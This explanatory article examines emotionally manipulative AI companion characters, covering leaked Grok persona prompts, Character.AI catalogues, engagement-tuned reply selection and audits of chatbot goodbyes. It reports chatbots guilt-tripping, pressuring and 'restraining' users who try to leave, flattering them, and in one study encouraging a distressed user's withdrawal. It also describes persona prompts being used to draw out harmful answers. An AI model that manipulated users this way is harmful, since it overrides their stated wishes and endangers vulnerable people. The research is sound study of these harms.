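# Emotionally manipulative AI companion personas and their effects on vulnerable users

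## What is an AI companion persona, and who talks to one?

An AI companion persona is a chatbot character with a set name, history and temperament, made for an ongoing personal relationship with its user. For example, a woman might spend an evening on her phone talking to Adrian, a character written as a possessive boyfriend. Around midnight she types that she has work in the morning and is going to bed. Adrian replies, "Fine, go. You always leave when I need you," and she stays another twenty minutes to apologise. Adrian is invented, but such replies do occur. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, lists simulated distress at a user's departure among the features that make a chat hard to end.

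Someone, perhaps a company employee or another user, wrote Adrian's character script. The script consists of the instructions, backstory, greeting and sample dialogue that define the character the software plays. The app typically puts it in a system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation and that the user usually never sees. Adrian's script makes him a volatile character, meaning he swings between affection and jealousy, anger, coldness or threats. If the woman wrote that she wanted to die, the software would ideally break character, meaning it would drop the role and speak plainly as a machine.

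Replika, Character.AI and Talkie are companion apps, which companies sell mainly for friendship, romance or role-play with such characters. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built for tasks, though many people also confide in them. Sources disagree about how much this difference matters. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report from a Stanford workshop that the AI company Anthropic helped to organise, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". JCOTS goes further and finds no meaningful distinction for policy purposes, since people have come to harm with both kinds of chatbot. Yet the same Virginia report cites a study of replies to teenagers in mental health emergencies, in which general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. That gap suggests that the type of product does matter.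 An assistant's maker also chooses one temperament for all its users, whereas someone deliberately made Adrian, in particular, jealous.

### Why people respond to automated text as if to a person

The underlying software is a large language model, a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Its makers train it on a vast body of writing, much of it from books and websites. They have the program predict the next fragment of a passage, adjust its internal numbers when the prediction is poor, and repeat this an enormous number of times. To write a reply, the trained model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The training text includes love letters, novels and quarrels, so the model can continue a jealous boyfriend's side of an argument as readily as a recipe. It does nothing between messages. If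 Adrian "remembers" last Tuesday, the app has stored something from that day and added it to the text the model receives.

Companies usually add another stage, in which they have people compare or rate replies and adjust the model towards the ones that score well. JCOTS traces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user whatever the facts, to this sort of tuning. The report also stresses that developers cannot know in advance how a model will answer a given message.

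Most users know that they are talking to a machine, but they respond socially anyway. The first known case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each message for keywords, swapped the pronouns and put the result into a template, so a user who typed "My boyfriend made me come here" got back "Your boyfriend made you come here". It did not understand what either sentence meant. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program over many months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could continue in private. This is only an anecdote, but it is telling because she had better reason than almost anyone to know what the program was.

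The tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify is now called the "ELIZA effect". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review explanations for it in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. One is that people may have evolved to detect minds too readily, because mistaking a rustling bush for a predator was far less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. Even simple shapes can trigger this habit. Viewers of a classic animation by the psychologists Heider and Simmel saw moving triangles and circles and described a chase, a fight and an escape. Language is a much stronger cue, since until recently only people produced it fluently. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the result, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and suggest that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to stop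 it.

Researchers disagree about how far ELIZA is a guide to modern models. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon collapses with ELIZA but survives with modern models, and they treat this as a real difference between the two. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might simply make the old illusion stronger. On either view, the impression a companion persona creates lasts through months of conversation, while ELIZA's might have lasted minutes. Users can have this impression without believing it. One American in a 2026 survey wrote that AI does not care about its user, "though it is good at making me feel like it does."

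### Kinds of product

The oldest commercial type is the single-companion app, such as Replika or Nomi. The user names one companion, shapes its looks and manner, and keeps it for months or years, while the company writes most of the underlying persona.

On Character.AI and Talkie, users write and publish character scripts, and other users pick a character from the catalogue to talk to. Each company supplies the model and the rules, but a character's temperament may come from a stranger who wrote the script in ten minutes.

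Some general chatbots also offer companion characters. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, gained animated companions in 2025, including a flirtatious young woman called Ani. People can also create a persona without a companion product by telling a general assistant who to be.

The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, according to a count cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five popular companion apps.

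### How many people use them

Published estimates of how many adults use AI for companionship range from about 4% to about a third, mostly because pollsters asked different questions.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports low-end estimates from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February. About half used chatbots, one in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Only 3% used Character.AI. Another 8% used Grok, but that figure covers every use of Grok, most of which may have nothing to do with Ani.

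*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a far larger figure, counting 27% of American adults online as "AI companion users". This broad category covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves, which 66% of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI for company when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. That 20% is a little over 5% of adults online, close to Pew's 4%. On comparable measures, then, the two surveys mostly agree that the share is small, on the order of ten million American adults.

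The Elon figures are more useful for describing this group. Of these users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, 19% had given it a name and 16% had customised its personality. The researchers did not ask whether anyone's chatbot was jealous or menacing. The closest findings are that 27% said their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, 6% said it at times discourages them from talking with other people, and 4% said it at times hurts their feelings. These are self-reports, and a user who stays online out of guilt may not describe it that way.

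British numbers follow the same pattern. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that 33% of 2,028 people in the UK had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. According to JCOTS, only 5% of those who sought emotional support from AI used a chatbot marketed for companionship. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users turn to AI for personal and emotional support, and a small minority talk to characters on apps such as Replika.

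*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Together, the surveys suggest that confiding in an assistant is fairly common and that maintaining a relationship with a scripted character is much rarer. They don't show how many of those characters are volatile.

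### The young, and the problem of which came first

The shares are higher among younger people. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, an article on a Russian technology news site, reports that the survey covered 15,925 people and ran from 28 May to 21 August. Opinions varied widely by country. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland.

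Most teenagers who use AI as a companion also have a close in-person friend, though some have only a chatbot. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% all used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have had such a friendship.

Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers warned that the survey can't show whether the chatbots caused it, because they questioned each person only once. One sixteen-year-old may have downloaded a companion because she was lonely. Another may have been content in March, spent the spring talking to a character instead of her classmates, and been lonely by June. A third may have moved to a new town, which left her both lonely and with empty evenings to fill, so neither the loneliness nor the companion use caused the other. All three could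 be in the same sample and give identical answers on the day of the survey. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly, or randomly assign some people to use a companion and others not to.

Loneliness is the painful sense of having less company, or worse company, than one wants, while isolation is having few people to talk to. The two often occur together, but a person can feel lonely while living with others, and some people live almost alone and do not mind. Isolation matters particularly with AI companions because an isolated user has nobody nearby to tell them when the character is talking nonsense.

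Emotional dependence means relying on a companion so heavily that its absence causes distress or its use displaces other parts of life. Fondness alone is not dependence. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 24% of users said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, but most of them may be no more dependent than someone who would miss a favourite radio programme.

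Trauma is lasting psychological injury from events such as violence, abuse or the threat of death. It can leave a person constantly on guard, or prone to relive the event when something resembles it. A character written to shout or threaten may closely resemble the event.

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality, typically through hallucinations (hearing or seeing what is not there) or delusions. A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds against clear evidence and that others in their culture do not share. A man who says that his companion loves him may be playing, speaking loosely, or mistaken about the technology, and would concede the point if pressed. If he is certain that the company is holding her prisoner and treats every denial as further proof, his belief fits the definition of a delusion.

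### Persuasion and manipulation

Every companion influences its user, and much of that influence is harmless or welcome. If a character reminds the woman that she has an early start and was miserable after her last late night, it is persuading her. The reminder is true and relevant to her decision, and she can weigh it and still stay up. Emotional manipulation is the use of guilt, fear, curiosity or pity to override what a person has said she wants to do. Adrian's midnight reply was manipulative because she had said she wanted to sleep, and it worked by making her feel cruel for leaving. It gave her no reason to change her mind.

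Adrian's appeal is a problem because it relies on an abandoned lover who does not exist, not because it is emotional. A friend who tells her that her sister is frightened for her also appeals to pity and fear, but the sister really is frightened.

She chose him, and that partly answers the charge of manipulation. People pay to be frightened by horror films, and nobody calls the director manipulative for frightening them. Jealousy between characters in a story, for a reader who wanted a jealous character, seems no worse than jealousy in a novel. It becomes a problem when it affects a decision outside the story, such as whether to sleep, spend money or ring her sister. JCOTS draws the boundary in a similar place, and counts as manipulation or exploitation cases where users struggle to disengage or are pressured to buy things or give up private information. The line will sometimes be blurry.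 A user who has asked for a character who begs her to stay has arguably agreed to some begging, though hardly to begging that keeps her in the chat the night before an exam.

The word "manipulative" is awkward for software because it ordinarily implies intent. A script can supply that intent, if whoever wrote it specified that the character should punish the user for leaving. But a model can produce the same reply without such an instruction. A model trained on thousands of fictional break-ups may plead at a goodbye because pleading is what usually comes next in the text. And if a company adjusts its model towards replies after which people keep chatting, and guilt keeps people chatting, the model will produce more guilt-inducing replies even though no one at the company asked for them or wanted them. JCOTS makes the general point that harm can result from design features without anyone intending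 it.

Whether a program can manipulate someone without wanting anything seems to be a question about the word "manipulate". The woman loses the same sleep whether a scriptwriter planned the behavior or it emerged from training, and a company that profits from the extra twenty minutes has little incentive to find out which. A company's sincere statement that it never intended to manipulate anyone is therefore weak evidence that its characters don't. One has to look at what the characters write when people try to leave, and at what those people do next.

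## How does a script turn a language model into a character?

Before every reply, the app sends the language model a document that contains a description of Adrian and the conversation so far. The model continues the document, and because the document describes Adrian, it replies as him.

### What the model receives

Apps differ, but the document typically opens with the system prompt, where the company sets general rules, such as reply length and forbidden topics. The character description comes next. Adrian is thirty-one, restores motorcycles, adores his girlfriend and hates it when she ignores him. Some scriptwriters add invented sample dialogue to show how he talks. The scriptwriter also writes Adrian's opening greeting, which the model receives as something he has already said. The app then adds stored memories, such as the name of the woman's sister, and the recent messages, ending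 with the one she has just typed. The document often finishes with Adrian's name and a colon, and the model writes what comes next.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers of models used on the companion app Chai, gives a default window of 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words. The character's personality can fill up to half of that window. Chai always keeps it there, but cuts the sample dialogue as the real conversation grows. Character.AI's software can drop the oldest messages first, according to *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计 [译]*, a Chinese translation of an engineering post from the company. According to the manual for SillyTavern, a program for role-play with language models, a 1,000-token character in a 2,048-token window leaves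 room for only about three exchanges.

Current models accept far more text than this, but what an app keeps and cuts still matters. Suppose the woman told Adrian in March that his sulking upset her. Unless the app saved that as a memory, it eventually drops out of the document, while the line about him hating it when she ignores him stays permanently.

The position of instructions also matters, and SillyTavern's manual suggests putting current ones near the end of the message history or after it. The manual also advises users to edit or regenerate any reply they dislike before continuing, because the model tends to repeat what is already in the conversation. A sulky reply left unchanged therefore makes another more likely.

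Many scripts are very short. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scriptwriter on Character.AI has to supply only a name and a greeting. The site also offers a "definition" field with room for 32,000 characters of text, but only 4% of the chatbots sampled in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) had one, and only 33% had a long description. For most chatbots, the model therefore supplies much of the temperament. Someone who types "cold mafia husband" and an opening line has not specified how he reacts when the user says goodbye, so the model draws on the fiction in its training text, where such men rarely respond kindly.

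### One message under two scripts

Suppose the woman writes, "I'm staying at my sister's this weekend, so I won't be on much." In one version of the script, Adrian is easygoing and secure, has friends of his own and likes hearing about hers. He replies, "Good, you've been missing her. Tell me if she still burns the pancakes." In the other version, he is madly in love and possessive, and he goes cold when she chooses other people over him. He replies, "Your sister again. No, go. I'm used to it."

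The model and its internal numbers are the same in both cases. The script changes only which words are likely to come next. Suppose "Good" has a 20% chance of being the first word after the calm script and "Your" has a 1% chance, and the jealous script reverses those chances. (These figures, like the replies, are invented.) Once the model has written "Your sister again", a kind ending becomes unlikely, because people who start a sentence that way seldom finish it kindly. But the model picks its words with some randomness, so the jealous Adrian will occasionally send a sweet reply. He can therefore alternate between warmth and jealousy even if his script calls only for jealousy.

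If the woman apologises and offers to come home on Sunday, her apology goes into the document too. The document now records a conversation in which coldness got Adrian what he wanted, so another cold reply would be a natural continuation.

### Ani, Bad Rudy and the conspiracist

The most detailed evidence about a major company's scripts comes from leaks. Elon Musk's company, then called xAI, launched Grok's companions, including Ani, on 14 July 2025. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* recounts that a user posted what they said were Ani's instructions the same day. A user called cyoungberg posted a fuller settings file, *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and *xAI Ani System Prompt* reproduces the text as the app assembled it for a chat. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts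 for Ani and several other personas. The two full copies of Ani's prompt match almost word for word, which suggests they are genuine, but both are unofficial and xAI may have rewritten the prompt since.

The prompt for Ani, xAI's companion character, includes the line "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS." A few lines later it adds, "You have an extremely jealous personality, you are possessive of the user." Ani is often described as "extremely jealous and possessive", but that exact wording appears in a fan-site profile, Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, rather than in the prompt. The prompt also casts her as a "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a "commited, codepedent relationship" (sic) who expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". In a codependent relationship, two people rely on each other to an unhealthy degree, so xAI chose an unhealthy kind of relationship as a selling point.

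Much of the rest of the prompt is harmless. Ani likes indie music and quiet nights, and grew up with a small dog named Dominus. But some of the instructions contradict each other. If someone is rude, Ani should be "cold and distant" but also shout expletives. She should chat as if she and the user had just met, yet she is in a committed relationship with him. She must not behave like an assistant, but general instructions at the end call for "a concise, voice-based AI assistant". A model given incompatible instructions may follow one in one reply and the other in the next, so some of Ani's mood swings could come from careless editing.

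A clinician would worry more about other lines in the prompt than about the jealousy. xAI instructs the model to make Ani "feel real and three-dimensional", and at least one man came to believe what she told him. It also tells the model to avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic, "as this feels unnatural", and to be sexually explicit and "initiate most of the time". Someone with a history of sexual assault may find such a conversation bearable only if asked first. The prompt doesn't cover what to do when a user is in danger, though xAI may have dealt with that elsewhere.

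According to the settings that cyoungberg posted, Grok also uses a language model to judge each exchange from Ani's point of view and adjust a "romance meter" that runs from 0 to 100. The meter's five bands are zero, neutral, interested, attracted and intimate. In the neutral band, kindness and real curiosity about Ani add 3 to 6 points, a light romantic remark adds 5 to 10, and opening up about one's "life, hardships, dreams" adds 1 to 3. Rudeness subtracts 3 to 8, and an advance that is too forward for this stage subtracts 5 to 10. In the intimate band, however, sexual compliments add 5 to 10.

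The score changes a line in Ani's prompt that sets her voice. Near zero she sounds "downhearted". In the attracted band the line includes "Now you expect better compliments and more attention sometimes", so a user who does well has to keep doing better. One outfit is also locked. If a user with fewer than 200 experience points asks Ani to change her clothes, they see the message "We need to reach level 3." These points must be separate from the score, since the meter stops at 100. Tech Dev Notes says her lingerie unlocks at level 5, as did some users on launch day, so xAI may have changed the threshold or set different ones for different outfits.

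xAI told the model to start sexual conversations with people Ani had barely met. The English copy in *xAI Ani System Prompt* has the "happy, curious voice" of the neutral band and already includes the instruction to be explicit. A higher score changed Ani's tone and wardrobe. The prompt therefore does not support the claim in *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, from the trade publication MediaPost, that Ani would "go full Literotica", a reference to a website for erotic stories, after a certain level of engagement.

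The points for hardship are smaller than the points for flirting, so their importance is easy to exaggerate, but they still reward confiding in a product, and someone with few friends may have a great deal to confide. However, a number that goes up and down may remind users that they are playing a game. Some users add such a number themselves. *Affection System Commands*, by the character creator nancho (2025), offers a ready-made instruction that makes any character print its affection level after every reply. The character's model makes up this number, as it does the rest of its text.

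Grok's other launch companion, a red panda named Rudy, is a real counterpart to the two Adrians. Rudy tells stories to children, but he also has a version called Bad Rudy. Bad Rudy has the same setting and list of greetings, but his system prompt describes him as "manipulative" and has him cry and play the victim one moment and threaten people the next. One of his goals is to "make the user question their own sanity for engaging with you". The prompt is so crude and plainly comic that most adults would take it as a joke, but a user who already doubts their own sanity might not.

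The conspiracist is less obviously a joke. In the passage that 404 Media quotes, xAI instructs the model to be suspicious of everything and adds, "Most people would call you a lunatic, but you sincerely believe you are correct." The next sentence is "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." These questions draw out the user's own suspicions, and a character who is suspicious of everything will tend to confirm them. Follow-up questions are harmless in themselves, and Grok's Socratic teaching style depends on them. MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* describes this persona as a prototype, so it is unclear how many people talked to it.

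Users who can't see the script can mistake the scriptwriter's intentions for the character's. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day, gave it a hidden goal for each conversation, and had 22 adults chat with it for a month. When Day kept probing a subject, participants saw more intention behind its replies and sometimes felt "pushed". When it announced that it was bored and changed the topic, they thought it was deliberately taking over. One woman concluded, "It has a mind of its own." When the researchers later revealed Day's goals, some participants felt more in control but others were disenchanted, so showing users the script has a drawback for some of them. With only 22 participants, these findings are only suggestive.

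### What the catalogues contain

Grok has a handful of companions and Character.AI has millions, so Character.AI's catalogue is a better guide to what people ask for when anyone can write a script. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million character descriptions between April and August 2025. They examined the 1,468 most popular characters in English, by likes and number of messages, and a random sample of 1,000.

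| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |

All these themes are more common among the popular characters, with violence and unhealthy attachment about twice as common. "Unhealthy attachment" is the closest match to Adrian, since it covers words like "jealous", "obsessive" and "overprotective". The description of one such character, which has 38 million messages, includes "Protective. Cocky. Blunt" and "Will kill for you."

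The share of popular characters who abuse the user must be lower than 22%, because the researchers applied the label to any explicit link to violence, including a character who kills for a living but is sweet to his girlfriend. Mafia members and other gangsters alone make up 8% of the popular sample. Some scripts do describe abuse of the user. In one, with 23 million messages, a boyfriend yells at the user and slaps them, with his short temper given as the reason. Another introduces an abusive man who hates the user, who has "suddenly found a way to make him fall in love". Popularity does not explain why people choose these characters, and the descriptions show what scriptwriters wanted, not what the characters went on to write.

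The sample of popular characters is probably the better guide to what users encounter. Lee and Joseph gathered about three million characters between July 2024 and January 2025 and found that 1.6% of them accounted for more than 80% of all interactions. Four of the ten most used characters open by insulting or threatening the user. Sukuna, a villain from a Japanese comic series, opens with "Bow down before me, you fool" and had 333 million chats. A character called Psychologist, who asks what brings the user here today, had 197 million.

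Lee and Joseph analysed 2.1 million English greetings. At least a quarter involved characters or people from an existing fandom, such as an anime series, a video game or a pop group. Drama with a boyfriend or husband was among the most popular themes, and the men ranged from supportive to jealous to abusive. In a common version, the man is cold and the user has to win his love. But the most popular romantic theme was a shy crush at school, which is very different from a romance with Adrian.

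The greetings also give the user a part to play, more often a weaker one than a stronger one. For example, a greeting that opens with the user in debt to a mafia boss puts the boss in charge before the user has typed anything. Lee and Joseph had two annotators, who did not know the purpose of the task, each compare the user's power with that of the other characters in 300 greetings. The annotators judged the user less powerful in 43% of cases and more powerful in 17%.

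### What the script does not control

Scriptwriters often don't get the character they asked for. Kieserman and colleagues read some 2,000 Reddit posts by Character.AI users. One user wanted a slow romance and complained that the character proposed marriage after a single compliment. Others said characters flirted with them in scenes between parents and children. Some scriptwriters warn in the greeting that they do not fully control what the character might say.

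A character depends partly on which replies the company counts as good. Chai Research, which makes the Chai app, described an early method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with a model that they had trained further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. They then trained a second, smaller model on millions of Chai conversations to estimate the probability that a user would keep talking after a given reply. For each user message, the main model produced four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest estimate.

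In a thirty-day trial with new users, this lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention, the share of people still using the app on day 30, by 12.1%. Irvine and colleagues also tried choosing the replies for which users were least likely to request a replacement. That lengthened conversations by 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two methods raised retention by 30.3%. In other tests, conversations grew by up to 70%.

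All of this could happen without any change to the scripts. If three of Adrian's four candidate replies wish the woman goodnight and the fourth is an accusation, the app will send the accusation as long as people usually answer accusations. The second model cannot distinguish a user who is enjoying herself from one who feels guilty, because it learned only from whether people kept typing.

In the method's favour, the results also show that the replies that best prolonged a conversation differed from those that best brought people back, presumably because people return for replies they like. A company that wants to keep its subscribers therefore has some reason not to make them miserable. The paper describes past work with a main model that was tiny by current standards, and it is not evidence of what Chai or its competitors do now.

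The model also tends to be sycophantic, whatever the script. This can work against a jealous character, who may stop sulking as soon as the user objects, but it can also reinforce him. If the woman says that her sister is plotting against her, the model's training favours agreeing with her, and so does the script, because the jealous Adrian wants her to himself.

A character can also change over a long conversation. Li and colleagues had earlier found that personas set by a system prompt fade within a few turns, as the model's attention to the prompt weakens. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere found that the default persona of a general assistant is unstable too. They had three openly available models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the numbers the models computed internally. The "assistant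 axis" is the difference between the average of these numbers across role-played answers and the average across answers in the model's normal manner. A model's position on the axis indicates how closely it is keeping to its default persona.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to fifteen turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The user's latest message predicted much of the model's position, and the length of the conversation was not the main cause of the shift. In one test a run of practical questions brought a model back, though a person in distress may not ask many of them.

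A language model can start acting like a possessive partner without a character script. In two conversations, models that began as ordinary assistants drifted into the role of a devoted companion. In one, a simulated user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. The model told the user, "I will be with you forever", and encouraged the withdrawal. In the other, the model endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind and did not treat it as an emergency.

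These findings are compatible with the fading that Li and colleagues observed. Adrian could forget that he restores motorcycles, a detail from his script, and still become more intense in response to what the woman tells him. This is an extrapolation, because Lu and colleagues did not give the models a companion's script in these conversations, none of the three was among the leading models, and the users were simulated.

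A volatile character probably starts far from the assistant end, because Lu and colleagues found traits such as "mercurial", "bitter" and "dramatic" at the opposite end. Across all the roles, harmful answers became more common with distance from the assistant, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance is not harmful in itself. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

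The researchers also tried adjusting a model's internal numbers whenever its position on the axis fell below a set floor, by just enough to bring it back up. When prompts used a persona to extract harmful answers, this cut such answers by nearly 60% without making the models worse at standard tests of ability. One model still agreed to play a crooked information broker, but it refused the illegal requests or steered them towards something lawful. A model may therefore be able to stay in character without doing everything the character would do, although the researchers did not test this with a jealous boyfriend persona.

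## What do companion characters do when a user tries to leave?

Companion characters often try to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, reports that five popular apps answered 37.4% of goodbyes with guilt, pressure, teasers or similar tactics. It also describes experiments on whether such replies keep users talking.

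### How often people say goodbye

Some users type a goodbye before closing an app, which gives the character a chance to answer. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found farewells in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early general chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from De Freitas's earlier research on loneliness. None of the three sets came from a catalogue app such as Talkie, where the rate could be different.

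In the longest conversations, the share rose above half. The researchers take this to mean that more involved users are more likely to say goodbye. But they searched each conversation from start to finish, and a long one has more chances to contain the word "bye", which may explain part of the rise. If the researchers are right, the people who talk to characters most also receive the most replies like Adrian's.

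### What the apps replied

For the audit, the researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, played the user. After it had exchanged four messages with the character, the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells", but they did not come from real users. Each conversation started afresh, so no character could draw on an earlier one. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random.

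Two people then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The table uses plainer names than the paper, where the guilt appeal is "emotional neglect" and the curiosity hook is "fear of missing out". The counts are out of 1,000 goodbyes because, like the average, they exclude Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies.

| Tactic | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
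| Guilt appeal | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Curiosity hook | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 58 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on with the previous topic | 12 |

These add up to 401, although only 374 replies were manipulative, so some must have used two tactics at once.

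The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but their definition of manipulation could still have been too broad. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", especially to a guest who gets up after four sentences, and the question hardly overrides anyone's wishes. But excluding all 128 replies in that category would still leave at least 246 coded as manipulative, or about a quarter of all goodbyes. The definition could also be much broader. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a later evaluation of AI assistants, uses an AI judge to look for cliffhangers and guilt language, but the judge also counts "Let's do it again soon!" as a hook. Any percentage for manipulation therefore depends heavily on the definition.

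The share of goodbyes that received a manipulative reply ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5%, Replika at 31% and Talkie at 57%. On the catalogue apps, some of the manipulation probably comes from the characters, since a character written as a possessive husband will take a goodbye badly on any app. That explanation works less well for Replika, where the company writes most of the persona. Chai's low figure is surprising because its maker had published a method for choosing replies that keep people typing. Either Chai had changed its method by 2025, or the method does not produce many manipulative replies to goodbyes.

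Flourish shows that a companion can simply accept a goodbye. It runs as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and at the time it had no advertisements or paid extras. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would be the exception. But it also has a single wellness persona rather than characters such as jealous husbands, so the audit can't separate the effect of the business model from that of the character.

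In a smaller test in November 2025, *Playing Games with My Heart* examined how characters on five apps responded to a message saying the user was going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged the user not to go and said it would miss them deeply, while those on Replika and Linky asked why. HiWaifu's character tried to make the user feel a little guilty, then described itself walking away. Paradot's sent only a picture of its own blank face. With one message per app, the test gives little indication of how often such replies occur, but it shows that they were still appearing months after the Harvard audit, and on apps the audit did not cover.

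### Whether the replies work

In May 2025, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The software then prompted participants to say goodbye by choosing one of three prewritten farewells. Jessie's reply depended on the group to which each participant had been randomly assigned. The control group got a kind farewell that wished them a calm and peaceful day, and each of the other five groups got one of the tactics. Participants could then press a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid them for any extra minutes but did not tell them beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money.

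| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Compared with control | Further seconds | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind farewell (control) | 0.23 | – | 16 | – |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 15.7 times | 98 | 6.1 times |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 6.9 times | 63 | 4.0 times |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 6.3 times | 55 | 3.5 times |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 4.3 times | 43 | 2.7 times |
| Guilt appeal | 0.93 | 4.0 times | 42 | 2.6 times |

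All five tactics the researchers tested kept people longer than the control did. They did not test the sixth, which was ignoring the goodbye, so Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) wrongly reports that all six worked.

The paper's headline claim is that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×", but the ratio in the table is 15.7. The 14 seems to be the increase over the control group, which is the ratio minus one, rounded down. The same subtraction turns the ratio for time, 6.1, into the paper's "5x longer", and the ratio for words, 7.0, into "6x more".

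Either way, the multiple is large mainly because most of the control group read Jessie's farewell and left. The curiosity hook added 82 seconds and between three and four messages. These messages averaged fewer than five words each, and a typical one was "Sure what is it?"

Some of that gain also comes from the choice of control reply. Jessie said she had one more thing to say and then waited, so anyone who wanted to hear it had to write back, while the control reply closed the conversation. A fairer comparison would include a friendly reply that left the conversation open without pressure, such as asking what time the user has to be up. Without one, the experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of giving people something to answer.

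The strongest tactic, the curiosity hook, also seems fairly rare, since it followed only 58 of 1,000 goodbyes in the audit. If the effects in the experiment carried over unchanged to the five apps, their mix of replies would add roughly half a message and 15 seconds to the average goodbye. This estimate is based on people who had met the character about 15 minutes earlier. A woman who has talked to Adrian for six months might stay much longer, or might have heard the tactic so often that she puts the phone down.

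### Curiosity, anger and good manners

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how much curiosity, anger, guilt and interest in continuing for fun they had felt just after Jessie's reply. They then used a mediation analysis to check whether each reply had raised a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly went on to write more or stay longer.

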